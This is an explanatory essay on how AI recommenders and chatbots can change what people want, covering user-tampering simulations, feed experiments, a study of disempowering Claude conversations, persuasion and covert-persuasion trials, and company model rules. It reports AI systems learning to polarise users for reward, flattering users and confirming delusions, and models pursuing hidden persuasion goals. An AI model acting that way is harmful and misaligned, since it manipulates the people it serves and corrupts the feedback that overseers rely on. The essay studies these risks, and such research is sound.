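| Use one privileged set of wants | It works well if the set is right | Someone has to choose the set |
| Act only if every version of the person does at least as well as without the system | It makes no version worse off | If the versions disagree, it may permit only doing nothing |

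Sunstein's standard, what people would choose if informed and unbiased, is one candidate for the privileged set. But it gives little guidance about the user who now enjoys gossip, because that user may have no false beliefs about gossip and no identifiable bias.

The last rule in the table is the most cautious, but it too can allow the change from B to A. It protects the user only from ending up worse off, by the original want, than with no system. If the user would score 0 with no system, the change does not make the user worse off in this sense, even though the user loses the 5 points that an honest system would have provided. The rule would forbid the change if the user also disliked being changed, as Bob does.

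Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight rules either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. They suspect that no rule can define the best action when wants change, but they are not entirely pessimistic, since people manage to help friends whose wants change without one. Their analysis assumes that the system knows all the wants a person could have and how each action would affect those wants. The rules disagree even then, so better prediction would not settle which one to use.

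*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that developers check whether AI systems satisfy people's preferences and also measure and limit how the systems affect the formation of those preferences. Developers would still have to decide which influences are acceptable. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability both to set goals and to achieve them. The user who now wants A achieves more goals than before but had less say in setting them.

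### Approval after the fact

A natural way to judge a change in what people want is to ask them afterwards whether they are glad of it. In *Paternalism* (1972), Dworkin described parents' restrictions as a wager that the child will later see that they were wise. Acland similarly argues for correcting people's ends by appealing to what they would prefer with more information or experience.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate what can go wrong with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. The assistant therefore supports her unhealthy habits. She ends up truly satisfied and approves of what it did, though she would have been horrified at the outcome when she first asked for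 help.

Alice's approval would be good evidence if people approved of good changes more often than bad ones. But a system that succeeds in changing someone's standards also changes the standards by which that person judges the change. Suppose that half of a system's changes are good for people, and that 95% of people approve afterwards whether the change was good or bad. Among those who approve, the share of good changes is still half, so their approval has added no information. If only 60% of people approved of bad changes, the share would rise to

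0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60) = 61%

which is a modest improvement. (These figures are invented.) A system that learned to win approval would move the 60% closer to 95%.

Regret is more informative than its absence. If a person has adopted the new want and still wishes the change had not happened, the change has failed even by that person's new standards. A designer could reasonably treat widespread regret as a reason to stop, without treating a lack of regret as permission to continue.

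Ignoring later approval altogether would be too strict. People who learn to read music or recover from an addiction also judge the result by standards they did not fully have before. A rule against any change that people would have rejected beforehand would prevent much of education and therapy.

Consent beforehand avoids part of the problem. A user who is tired of wanting gossip could ask the system to encourage an interest in history, and the change would then serve an end the user already has. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly represent such a wish about one's own wants, and suggest extending it to let people score the change from one set of wants to another. But people may not understand beforehand what they are agreeing to, like the student who cannot imagine twenty years of surgery. It is also unclear how long consent lasts. In another version of Alice's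 story, she tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later orders it to ignore that instruction, so the assistant has to disobey one of her orders.

How the change came about also matters. Ben-Moshe asked whether a person could come to accept a standard by deliberating from their existing views. By that test, a user who is convinced by an argument for taking up history differs from one who comes to want gossip because the system quietly removed essays from the feed. Both may be equally happy afterwards, so to tell them apart an assessor needs a record of what the system did and a view about which kinds of influence are legitimate.

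### Experiments on simulated users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines "user tampering" as a recommender system's manipulation of users' opinions to increase long-term engagement. In the paper's causal diagram, a recommendation affects the user's hidden opinions, which affect later clicks, which affect the system's reward. If a system can get more reward by influencing opinions in this way, Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable", though the system may never learn it.

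Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore define separately when a system *exploits* user tampering. Their definition compares the system with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. If the two would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the real system exploits user tampering. This distinguishes a system that changes people by accident from one whose behaviour depends on changing them, without referring to intentions.

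They also distinguish user tampering from reward tampering, in which a system interferes with its own reward function. In user tampering, the reward function, such as one point per click, stays as the designers wrote it, and only the user changes. Several proposed remedies for reward tampering do not work for user tampering, because they would require that the user's opinions have no effect on the clicks the system observes, and a recommender has to learn from those clicks.

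Kasirzadeh and Evans built a simulation in which a system recommends 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They assumed, based on research into polarisation, that seeing an article from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click on articles from their own side. They trained the system with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. With left-wing users, it used roughly the first quarter of the session to infer their views, recommended mostly right-wing articles in the second quarter, and recommended left-wing articles for the rest. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrists, whom it could not polarise, it recommended what they already liked.

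A crude comparison system, which tried sources at random and then kept to the most popular, earned similar rewards without this strategy. But the trained system learned the strategy each time the researchers repeated the training. A small advantage, perhaps too small for a company to notice, may therefore be enough to produce the behaviour. The researchers wrote the polarisation effect into the simulation, so the experiment shows that a system can discover and use such an effect, but not how strong the effect is in real people.

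Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to estimate how a new recommender system would change users' preferences before a company releases it. Their method trains a model on records of what users saw and chose, and uses it to infer their preferences and predict the changes. It then compares the predicted changes with "safe shifts", changes that the designers have some reason to trust. One candidate is no change, and another is the change that would happen if users saw a random selection of items, which the researchers use as a rough substitute for life without a recommender.

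The comparison scores the items users would choose under the new system twice, once by the preferences they would then have and once by the preferences they would have had under the safe shift. A large gap suggests that the system looks good only because it has changed its users. In the A and B example, with the original want as the safe standard, the score is 8.1 by the new preferences and 0 by the original want, so the gap is 8.1.

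Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users who, following a theory by Bernheim and others, partly choose preferences that are convenient given what they expect to see. They compared a system that maximised only immediate engagement, one that used reinforcement learning to maximise it over time, and one that did the same but also lost points for departing from the safe shifts. The total scores over ten steps were:

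| System | By preferences at the time | By initial preferences | By preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system scored highest when judged by the preferences it had helped to create, but its value was slightly negative when judged by the users' original preferences. The penalty largely fixed this problem but reduced engagement by about 30%. The penalty worked almost as well when the researchers trained the system on a learned model of users instead of giving it the true rules for how their preferences changed.

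The method's main weakness is the choice of safe shifts. A random feed also influences people, and those who use one for a year will not develop as they would have with no feed. The penalty also applies to every other change, so it would discourage a system from introducing someone to a lasting and welcome new interest. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the method is conservative and that they designed their environment to give the long-term system an incentive to change preferences.

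An AI system can change what people want even if it works from a fixed record of their values. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* describes a simulation in which simulated people choose among four options with the same long-run rewards. An AI system repeatedly suggests the best option and slightly raises its value, with 1/200 of the force of the random fluctuations. Over 10,000 steps, the people end up choosing one option almost exclusively, while earning much more reward than they would without the AI. The result is similar if the AI uses only the values they had at the start. A commenter on the post objected that people value having several good options, so an AI that had really learned their values would preserve them. The reply was that this preference needs separate protection, because a system that weighs it against everything else may sacrifice it.

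Real users' preferences may be harder to change than those of simulated users. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to protect their existing preferences, and cites surveys in which users say they choose content strategically. People can protect their preferences this way only against changes they notice.

### Experiments on real feeds

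In the first large field experiments, run during the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the ranking algorithm on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological feed, removed reshared posts, or reduced posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, similarly found only limited effects in experiments on YouTube recommendations.

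Later experiments changed feeds more selectively. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people on X. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic views. Participants saw their usual feeds for three days. For the next week, the extension moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

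Participants who saw fewer such posts rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. The 95% confidence interval for the first result runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect may be very small. Piccardi and colleagues also report that 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, and people can hardly resist or consent to an influence they do not notice.

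Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They randomly assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X to their usual feeds or to one of five alternative rankings for up to six months around the 2024 US election. The changes included promoting compassionate or well-reasoned posts, with or without demoting hostile ones, and adding news from reliable sources.

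Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one fell by about 1.5 degrees out of 100, partly because they felt cooler towards their own side. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other side or support for partisan violence. They could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so a platform that adopted these rankings might have a larger effect.

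Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, so a system that counted only their current satisfaction would have rejected the new rankings. A platform could still defend the change as good for society, but that defence would not be paternalistic. To defend it as good for users, the platform would need to show a benefit they would recognise, and the experiment found no gain in well-being.

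In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one, chosen at random (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before. Among these users, turning the algorithm on increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, than those who stayed on the chronological feed. Their party allegiance and their hostility to the other party did not detectably change.

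Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect on users who already had it on. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is because the algorithm changed which accounts people followed. It promoted conservative activists, and users who had newly switched to it became more likely to follow them. Users would still see those accounts in a chronological feed because they had chosen to follow them. This could also explain why the earlier Meta experiments, which turned an algorithm off, found no political effects. But the researchers cannot rule out that people who had chosen the chronological feed differ from other users in ways that make them react differently.

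These experiments measure something close to ends. A worse opinion of Zelensky may rest on new factual beliefs, true or false, which belong with P. Gauthier and colleagues also found a change in which policies people consider most important. That change and a new wish to see posts by political activists are closer to changes in U.

The experiments also do not show that any platform exploits user tampering in Kasirzadeh and Evans's sense. X's algorithm favours posts that attract many likes, and it may have changed users' opinions without the change improving its performance. To test for user tampering, researchers would have to compare it with a system whose training left out the effects of recommendations on later preferences. A controlled experiment in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) comes somewhat closer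 to the mechanism. It provides causal evidence that rewarding engagement and personalising rankings together increase polarisation in an audience, but it does not test whether a system learns to polarise people because doing so improves its performance.

If Gauthier and colleagues are right that the algorithmic feed led users to follow new accounts, their result also weakens a familiar safeguard, the ability to opt out. Sunstein's case for soft measures relies on people being able to do this easily. On X in 2023, a user could leave the algorithmic feed by choosing another tab, which restored the chronological order of posts but not the user's earlier list of followed accounts. A user who had come to like the new accounts would have no wish to remove them.

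## Chatbots that advise on personal decisions

A recommender system influences people who have not asked it for advice. People do ask chatbots whether to leave a partner or quit a job, and the answer can affect every part of the decision. Suppose Nadia, a payroll manager, wants to give up a secure job to open a bakery. She scores staying at 50, a bakery that survives at 90 and one that fails at 20, and she thinks the bakery has a 70% chance of surviving. (The numbers are invented.) Leaving then scores

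0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 20 = 69

A chatbot with good data on small bakeries puts the chance at 35%, which gives

0.35 × 90 + 0.65 × 20 = 44.5

Nadia should stay in her job, given her own values. A chatbot that tells her this corrects P, her estimate of the bakery's chance of success. A chatbot that endorses her 70% estimate to please her leaves the mistake in place. A chatbot could instead change U, the value she places on each outcome, by persuading her that a failed bakery would be worth 30 because she would at least have tried. Leaving would then score 51 even at the lower chance of success. The chatbot could also write her resignation letter before she has made up her mind, and she might simply send it.

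### What happens in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for these three kinds of influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. By values they mean lasting principles, not passing preferences. They think people have to discover their own values, so an AI system that substitutes its own value judgments risks disempowering people even if it is well-intentioned.

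Because a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They also looked for signs that it had actually happened, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief:

| What may be distorted | Example of severe potential | Share with severe potential | Share with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
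| Value judgments | The user relies on the chatbot for moral judgment | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

If people held 100 million chatbot conversations a day, the first rate would amount to about 76,000 of them. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

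A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the rating on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test, because a rater that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

The first row of the table concerns P. The second comes closest to U, but it measures who makes the judgment, not whether anyone's values changed. If Nadia asks whether leaving would make her a bad mother and accepts the answer, she has handed over a value judgment even if the answer matches what she believes. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone is not disempowering in itself, and they don't count every lost skill as a loss of power. On their view, people who have GPS are no worse off for losing the ability to navigate by the stars, but losing the ability to judge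 what matters would be different.

The absence of detected cases in the second row is only weakly reassuring. The researchers could detect a case only if the user said something revealing in the same conversation, and a person who has fully adopted the chatbot's values has no reason to express regret.

When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it mostly did so by agreeing with them. It confirmed some users' elaborate theories that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them, and treated ordinary technical glitches as proof. It invented facts less often than it agreed with users or gave precise answers to questions nobody could answer precisely. The doubtful claims were most often about what somebody else was thinking or feeling.

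In the most common pattern, users sought these confirmations and built on them. In the conversations about actions, some users asked for complete scripts for romantic messages, including emojis and how many hours to wait before sending. Some who had sent messages Claude drafted later said the words were not really theirs.

### How users rated these conversations

In a separate set of Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average, and this held for all three kinds of distortion. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, ratings fell below average when a conversation showed signs that the user had made a value judgment or taken an action that was not authentically their own. But users who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them still rated their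 conversations favourably.

People can sometimes tell that a message does not sound like them, but a false belief seems true to the person who holds it. An error about means may not come to light until the plan fails, and Nadia's bakery might take two years to fail, long after she had rated the conversation that encouraged her to open it.

This matters for training, because developers often train chatbots to produce replies that people prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores replies during training. Its developers had designed it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential to disempower the user, and it did not reliably discourage such replies. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings might also reflect a real wish to hand over decisions. As with recommender systems, approval alone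 does not show whether a chatbot has served people's wants or only their moods.

The study cannot show that Claude caused the distortions, because it has no comparison group of similar people who did not use a chatbot. People who already believe that their neighbours are spying on them may be more likely to seek confirmation, and a man who regrets sending Claude's message might have written a worse one himself. Among the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common after May 2025, at about the time Anthropic released new models. But the increase may also reflect a change in who gave ratings, or users' growing trust in AI.

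### Experiments on manipulation and persuasion

Experiments can test causation directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers, who worked at Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on questions about public policy, finance and health.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the question with the model for at least five exchanges, while a control group read information cards. The model had a hidden goal of arguing for one side. In one version, the researchers told it to use particular manipulative tactics, and in another they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison measures what the conversation added to one-sided information.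 Participants then gave their view again and chose whether to support it with a commitment in principle and with money.

Philosophers don't agree on a general definition of manipulation. Under one working definition, manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts, whereas rational persuasion offers evidence that the person can examine. On this definition, manipulation always involves a harmful process, even if the result is good. Suppose a chatbot invents a frightening statistic to stop Nadia from opening a bakery that would have ruined her. The chatbot has served her ends but still wronged her, so being right about her ends does not justify every method of correcting her means.

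The model changed people's beliefs and behaviour by amounts that varied with the topic and the country. Its frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict its success, so a company cannot estimate its chatbot's influence simply by counting those tactics in transcripts. The measure of success also includes people who changed their minds because of good arguments.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than world championship debaters and professional canvassers across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from supplying more information more quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI system that was limited to human speed and message length.

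Information acts mainly on P, so this result suggests that AI systems persuade largely by changing beliefs about facts. The new beliefs may not be more accurate than the old ones. In an earlier study, published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made AI systems more persuasive also made them less accurate. Even accurate information can steer people if it covers only some of the things they care about, as Sunstein feared with fuel labels.

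In the 2026 study, the AI system was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. The donation alone does not show whether a donor learned what the charity achieves, which concerns P, or came to care more about distant children, which concerns U.

### Open and hidden persuasion

A chatbot could also try to influence people gradually, without telling them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second group used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

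Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, enough to take an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to take the same person to about the 64th. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The researchers conclude that survey experiments, which assign people to openly persuasive conversations, probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into such conversations. This is less reassuring about personal decisions. The hidden persuader could try to persuade people only when economic policy came up, which few people discuss often, but Nadia brings up the bakery herself, perhaps every day, and asks for arguments.

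Nadia might also be harder to influence, since she knows more about her own life than most people know about economic policy. In one of the advice studies discussed earlier, participants liked an AI system's advice but did not change their behavior when real incentives were at stake. None of these experiments followed people through a decision like hers.

The policy result also mixes means and ends. People may support a tax cut because they expect it to create jobs, or because they care more about low taxes than about public services. A change in either could produce the 21-point shift. In the studies by Google DeepMind, questions about money and health probably depend more on forecasts, but a choice of investment still partly reflects how much risk a person will accept. These experiments show that a conversation can change beliefs, attitudes and actions, but not whether it changes what people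 want for its own sake.

### OpenAI's rules

Chatbot companies have written rules about how their models should treat a user who seems to be making a mistake. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the five values that now organise the document: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

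*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the spec's passage on paternalism. OpenAI does not want a model that follows instructions only literally or seeks immediate approval. But it warns that a model substitutes its own judgment for the user's when it privately decides what they "really" want. The model should consider how the user might react to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think. It can point out, for example, that the user may regret sending an angry email. But a forecast of the user's eventual choice does not count as "a decision the user has already made".

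The same distinction between prediction and consent arose with unconscious patients. OpenAI applies it to users who can respond, so a better prediction gives the model useful information to share with them but does not replace their consent. If the model expects that a user would not endorse their own request on reflection, it should check with them, and it may offer a safer alternative.

OpenAI is stricter when the model acts on a user's behalf. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example in which the model must book a business trip to London for no more than $4,000 and within 24 hours. It must not exceed those limits, even if doing so would serve the user's interests. The user has chosen the end, and the model may know a better way to achieve it, but it must ask before using it. OpenAI therefore rejects the idea that predicting better gives a machine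 the right to correct people's means on its own.

In another example, a user has told the model not to let them order sweets on impulse. If the user later asks for a chocolate cake, the model should ask whether they want to make an exception, and order the cake if they say yes. If the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, the model should order them without asking. OpenAI therefore uses the earlier instruction to justify a short delay but lets the later decision prevail. Mowshowitz thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly, for instance with a rule that is hard to undo. The disagreement is about which of a person's conflicting wishes should count, as in the cases of the soda drinker and Alice's orders about unhealthy food.

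The model may also use what it has learned about a user's priorities. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of someone asking for help comparing job offers. The model can consider that the person earlier said they wanted predictable hours, as long as it shows this assumption and lets them correct it. This is a sensible safeguard against the model using an outdated or invented U without the person noticing.

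### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic calls its equivalent of OpenAI's Model Spec a constitution. The version published in January 2026 puts more weight on Claude's character and judgment, whereas Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as principles and rules of action. Anthropic asks Claude to attend to a person's immediate desires, the final goals behind them, and the unstated standards a good answer should meet. Claude should also respect the person's autonomy and care about their wellbeing, including in the long run.

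Anthropic's instructions on autonomy resemble OpenAI's. Claude may voice concern about a decision within someone's own life, but should respect their right to make it. If someone wants help with a legal activity that would endanger only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally err on the side of autonomy. Anthropic also tells Claude not to add needless warnings or lecture people who have not asked for moral advice. When Claude declines to help, it should say so instead of quietly giving a worse answer.

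Anthropic wants Claude to help people out of care for their overall flourishing, without being paternalistic. Claude should avoid encouraging people to rely on it in ways they would not endorse on reflection. The right kind of help depends on the person's own ends. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, and Claude can simply write it. If the person has said that they want to improve their skills, Claude should take that into account.

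Anthropic's distinction between immediate desires and final goals resembles the one between means and ends. In one of its examples, a user asks Claude to fix a bug. The user presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but does not have to fix them. Claude uses the final goal to decide what to mention, but this does not give it the right to pursue that goal in whatever way it thinks best.

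OpenAI and Anthropic both mainly limit their models to influencing a user's decision through honest conversation, without taking the decision away. Neither company bases this limit on the distinction between means and ends. Both let the model discuss a user's ends. OpenAI lets it help people see that a harder choice fits their "deeper commitments", and Anthropic lets it take an interest in their long-term flourishing. Both also restrict the model's power over means.

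Both companies also refer to what people would want on reflection. That standard covers means as well as ends, because reflection can show a person that their forecast was wrong or lead them to care about something new. The model has to predict what the person would want on reflection, often with no way to check.

These rules describe what the companies want, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not fully follow the revised version. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations that took place before either company published the versions compared here, so the study does not test those versions, but it shows how far a chatbot can depart from an aim as simple as not flattering people.

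### Applying the rules to Nadia

Suppose Nadia asks for help with her business plan and resignation letter. Under both companies' rules, the chatbot should tell her that 70% seems too optimistic and explain how it reached its own estimate of 35%. If she still wants to leave, it should help her write a good letter. A bakery is legal and the risk is mostly hers, so neither company's approach to autonomy gives the chatbot a good reason to refuse. If she planned to spend her husband's savings without telling him, the chatbot could object on his behalf without being paternalistic.

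If Nadia asked in the spring to be stopped from quitting on impulse, OpenAI's rule about the sweets suggests the chatbot should remind her of that request and ask whether she means to make an exception. If she also said she valued predictable hours, the chatbot can mention that bakers often start work before dawn and ask whether she still cares about her hours.

Anthropic's emphasis on final goals might lead the chatbot to ask why she wants to leave. If she mainly wants to get away from her manager, another payroll job would achieve that with much less risk, and suggesting such a job would correct her means. If she wants to be a baker for its own sake, the same suggestion would steer her away from her end. The chatbot could easily mistake one case for the other, particularly if she has spent the whole conversation complaining about her manager.

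She might then ask directly whether she should leave. At a 35% chance of survival, the answer depends on *f*, the score she gives a failed bakery. Leaving is better if

0.35 × 90 + 0.65 × *f* > 50

which holds when *f* is above about 28. She said 20 at the start, but people rarely know such numbers precisely, and a few minutes' talk about either courage or debt could move hers across the line. The chatbot would then have changed her decision without altering the forecast or saying anything false. It could show her that the decision turns on how bad failure would be and ask her to think about that, preferably before it offers a view.

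The companies' general principles do not settle how hard the chatbot should push. Giving the 35% figure once, with the reasons, leaves Nadia free to decide. Repeating it in every reply while she is choosing a shop sign would wear her down, even though the figure is accurate. A warning placed where she is likely to miss it would not help her either. People differ in how much challenge they want, and Nadia may want more in the months before she resigns than in the week after.

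### AI that promotes flourishing

Some researchers think chatbots should do more than avoid harm and follow instructions. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, calls for AI systems that remain safe and actively support human flourishing. It compares most current safety work to early psychology, which studied illness and had less to offer on what makes a life go well. A chatbot could meet every safety requirement and still give Nadia a bland list of pros and cons that doesn't help her.

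Laukkonen and colleagues take flourishing to include health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships. These are ends, so an AI system that promoted them all could easily become an ends paternalist. They warn that a system meant to encourage flourishing may contain hidden assumptions about what is good, push its users towards a narrow set of values, and justify this as kindness.

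They would let individuals and communities decide what the system should aim for. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them act in line with their own higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. Users could choose a chatbot that simply follows instructions or one that supports their long-term development.

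Consent is a better basis for this than a company's theory of the good life. If Nadia asks for a coach that challenges her whenever she is about to give up on a plan, its challenges serve an end she already has. But many users will never choose, so the company still has to set a default. A chatbot that promotes close relationships by default might reasonably ask Nadia how her family feels about the bakery. It would go too far if it kept steering her towards her family after she said she wanted to put her work first.

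Consent also has to come before the influence it is supposed to justify. If a chatbot has already persuaded someone to care about self-improvement, it has partly caused that person's agreement to a self-improvement coach. People may also consent to "flourishing" without knowing what the system will treat as flourishing. The diverse communities and many centres of oversight that the researchers call for would reduce any one company's influence, but a community can be paternalistic towards its members too.

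### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers, doctors and financial advisers also know more than the people they advise, and in many places the law holds them to a fiduciary duty of loyalty. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) proposes a similar duty for chatbots that present themselves as advisers. The companies that design and deploy these chatbots could bear the legal responsibility.

This duty would address motives, which the argument from better prediction leaves out. If Nadia asked about small-business loans and the chatbot's maker received money from payday lenders, the chatbot would have to disclose the payments. It would also have to protect what she said in confidence, and it could not prolong conversations at the expense of her mental health. OpenAI's rules contain a narrower version of the same idea. Under these rules, according to Clubic, a model should not push a paid subscription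 on users who say they are short of money and whose needs are modest.

Requiring a chatbot to be loyal to its user does not settle what is in the user's best interest. Erickson expects critics to object that a loyal chatbot would refuse to recommend a vape because vaping is unhealthy. He replies that it should usually act as an adviser rather than a moral authority. It could provide information about tobacco or gambling and warn of the risks, but would refuse to give advice on self-harm. He suggests deciding which harms it should prevent by asking how severe and likely they are, whether they happen suddenly or gradually, and whether they affect only the user.

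These questions concern the size and kind of harm, so the answers could justify overriding a person's end if the harm were serious enough. A person who asks for advice on self-harm may have made no factual mistake, so it is difficult to describe every refusal as a correction of means. Refusing is still defensible, since the wish may come from a temporary crisis and nobody owes another person help in carrying it out.

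The American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers make a distinction much like the one between means and ends. A lawyer must follow the client's decisions about the objectives of the case and must consult the client about the means. Clients are expected to normally defer to the lawyer's expertise on technical and legal tactics, but lawyers are expected to usually defer to clients on how much to spend and on concern for other people whom a tactic might hurt. These choices of means involve the client's other ends. By the same reasoning, a chatbot could choose the layout of Nadia's loan application but would have to ask her before offering her house as security.

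## A superintelligent adviser that says only true things

The chatbot advising Nadia could only guess whether a few minutes' talk about courage or debt would change how she felt about a failed bakery. A superintelligent adviser, an AI system far more capable than any person, might foresee how each true statement would change what she wanted, and how the order of the statements would affect the result. If this hypothetical adviser also never says anything false, it seems to deal only with means, like the fully informed government in Sunstein's thought experiment, because it only corrects beliefs. But it still has to choose which true statement to make first, and that choice could change what she wants.

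### Three reports about two careers

Iris is 18 and cannot decide whether to become a doctor or a composer. On a scale of her preference, 0 means she wants both careers equally, a positive number means she would rather be a doctor, and a negative number means she would rather be a composer. She starts at 0.

The adviser has three true reports for her. One describes a night on a children's ward, and another describes how a single doctor improved the health of a remote valley. Both make her want to be a doctor. The third is a composer's account of hearing an orchestra play her work for the first time, and it makes Iris want to compose. The first report she hears moves her 4 points, the next 2 and the last 1, because she starts to build her life around whatever inspires her first. (The model and its numbers are invented.) Where she ends up depends on when she hears about the concert:

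| Place of the concert report | Calculation | What Iris wants |
|---|---|---|
| First | −4 + 2 + 1 = −1 | To compose |
| Second | 4 − 2 + 1 = +3 | To be a doctor |
| Last | 4 + 2 − 1 = +5 | To be a doctor, more strongly |

Any further reports would move her by ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. These steps never add up to more than 1, so even an endless series of reports about medicine could not move her from −1 past zero and change her goal.

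In all three cases Iris has heard the same facts and believes nothing false. If the reports had changed only her beliefs, and she reasoned perfectly, their order would have made no difference. Suppose she thinks she is as likely to finish medical school as to drop out, which is odds of 1 to 1, and three pieces of evidence multiply those odds by 3, 2 and ¼. In any order, her odds of finishing become

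1 × 3 × 2 × ¼ = 1.5

to 1. Real people's beliefs do depend somewhat on the order of the evidence, but an adviser can correct that error by going back over it. No evidence shows which goal Iris ought to have ended up with.

She started out wanting both careers equally, so an adviser that tried only to serve her original ends would have no reason to prefer one order to another, yet it would know that the order would decide her career. It could steer her further by leaving things out. Telling her only about the two medical reports would take her to +6, and telling her only about the concert would take her to −4. If it said nothing, the next person who inspired her would influence her choice instead.

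The problem arises whenever true statements can change what someone wants and the speaker can predict how, even though real people are harder to steer than Iris. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a chatbot barely changed people's political views.

### Free will and manipulation

Most people would say the adviser had manipulated Iris if it began with the ward because it wanted more doctors, but had counseled her if it simply told her what she needed to know. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that people make this distinction using an intuition about free will that would be of little use to a superintelligent AI.

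Byrnes is looking for a safe way to build AI with motives loosely modelled on human ones. He worries that a system motivated both to give people pleasure and to respect their norms might gradually change those norms until people accepted a life of constant drug-induced bliss. A precise definition of manipulation could help prevent this.

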